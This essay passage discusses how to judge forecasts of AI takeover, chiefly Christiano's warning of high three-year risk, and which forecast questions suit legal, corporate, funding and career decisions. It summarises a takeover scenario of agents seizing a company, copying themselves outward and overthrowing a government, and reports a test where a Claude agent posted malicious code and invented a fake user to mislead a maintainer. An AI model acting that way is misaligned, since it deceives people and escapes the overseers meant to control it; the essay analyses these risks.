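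The experts' better record on AI is still a reason to trust them more about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but not much of one to trust them about what happens next. The two groups still disagreed about extinction when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, and none of the four AI results bears on that disagreement. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but most of them won't bear on it either.

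*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. If a good record were enough to justify trusting a forecaster, we should now trust the bots about as much as the professionals on whether AI will take over, but I doubt many people would.

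### A high risk within three years

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. (A week later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.)

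Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and if "you or me or Donald Trump" wanted to stop them, we would do no better than an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. The definition is fairly good because it doesn't require anyone to die, so people could be alive to see that a takeover had happened. But a clairvoyant would still have to ask whether it counts if no single person could stop the AI systems but the US government and its allies could do so together.

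Christiano called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes that governments will slow it down. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. Quoting "10% in one year and 50% in three" therefore mixes a forecast of what will happen with a forecast of what would happen if development continued as fast as possible.

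Suppose development does continue at full speed and nothing has happened by November 2029. Christiano gave that a 50% chance, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gave it 99%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the sceptic about twice as much, which is a modest penalty for such an alarming forecast. A single quiet year would count for even less. If the two forecasts of the risk for that year were 10% and 0.3%, it would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. And if governments do slow development, Christiano's 50% forecast will never be tested.

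Christiano also made a forecast that is easier to check, giving maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose the sceptic says 2%. Having no superintelligence by November 2027 would favour the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1, more than a year without a takeover would, while having it by then would favour Christiano by about 17 to 1. Somebody would have to define superintelligence first, and a superintelligence that stayed under control would count against the rest of his warning.

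Earlier signs could help too. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind. AI begins improving itself rapidly, and a swarm of agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Agents that a company had lost control of and couldn't shut down would be strong evidence for this scenario. If AI took over most AI research and progress barely sped up, that would be good evidence against it.

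A lack of bad news would be weaker evidence, because Christiano doubts that today's risk assessment and governance are good enough to detect when things start going wrong. He may well be right, but Barnett and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning because it makes the theory compatible with years without bad news.

Christiano thinks the signs so far are roughly what we might see shortly before something really bad. One is the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes another, from a test by AISI. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but people who expect no takeover could have predicted that too. The fake user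 is more worrying, though it fits both an agent that cheats to finish a task and one that wants power.

Christiano could make his three-year warning much easier to judge before the three years are up by listing what he would expect to see in 2027 and 2028 if he were wrong. He did something similar when he made the olympiad bet, writing that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

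### Which question for which decision

Sempere thinks forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision, and that people rarely write questions about AI with one in mind. The decision also determines how much vagueness is tolerable.

A **legal trigger**, such as a rule that forces a company to stop training a model, needs a crisp question because companies have to know in advance whether they are complying, and their lawyers will contest anything open to interpretation. Any single trigger will miss most of the danger, and companies may try to stay just below it. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by using several triggers. In the example above, adding a second crisp question that covered a different quarter of takeovers would raise the information from 0.124 to 0.269 bits, as much as adding the vague question did.

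For a **company threshold**, a crisp test can start a review, and reviewers can then ask the vaguer question "Could this system escape our control if it tried?" to guide the decision. A company can delay a release without proving its suspicions in court. With judges who are wrong 20% of the time, half of all alarms would be false, but a few unnecessary delays do far less harm than a takeover. The company shouldn't be its own judge, though, because it makes money when the answer is no.

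A mix of vague and crisp questions suits a **research budget**. A funder can move money gradually as probabilities change and never needs a final Yes or No, so it can ask the vague question every year and use the crisp ones to check whether its forecasters are paying attention. It could also pay to test the judges on simulated takeovers where the organisers know the answer. If the judges are wrong more than a quarter of the time, the funder should rely more on the crisp questions.

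A **career plan** can use the vaguest question, because only one person has to understand it. Someone considering six years of training for AI policy wants to know when their own work will stop making a difference, and nobody else has to agree on when that is. If they accept Christiano's even odds and expect development to continue at full speed, the training has at least an even chance of finishing too late. They should still write down a few things they expect to see by the end of next year, and what they'll do if they don't see them, because nobody else will score this forecast.
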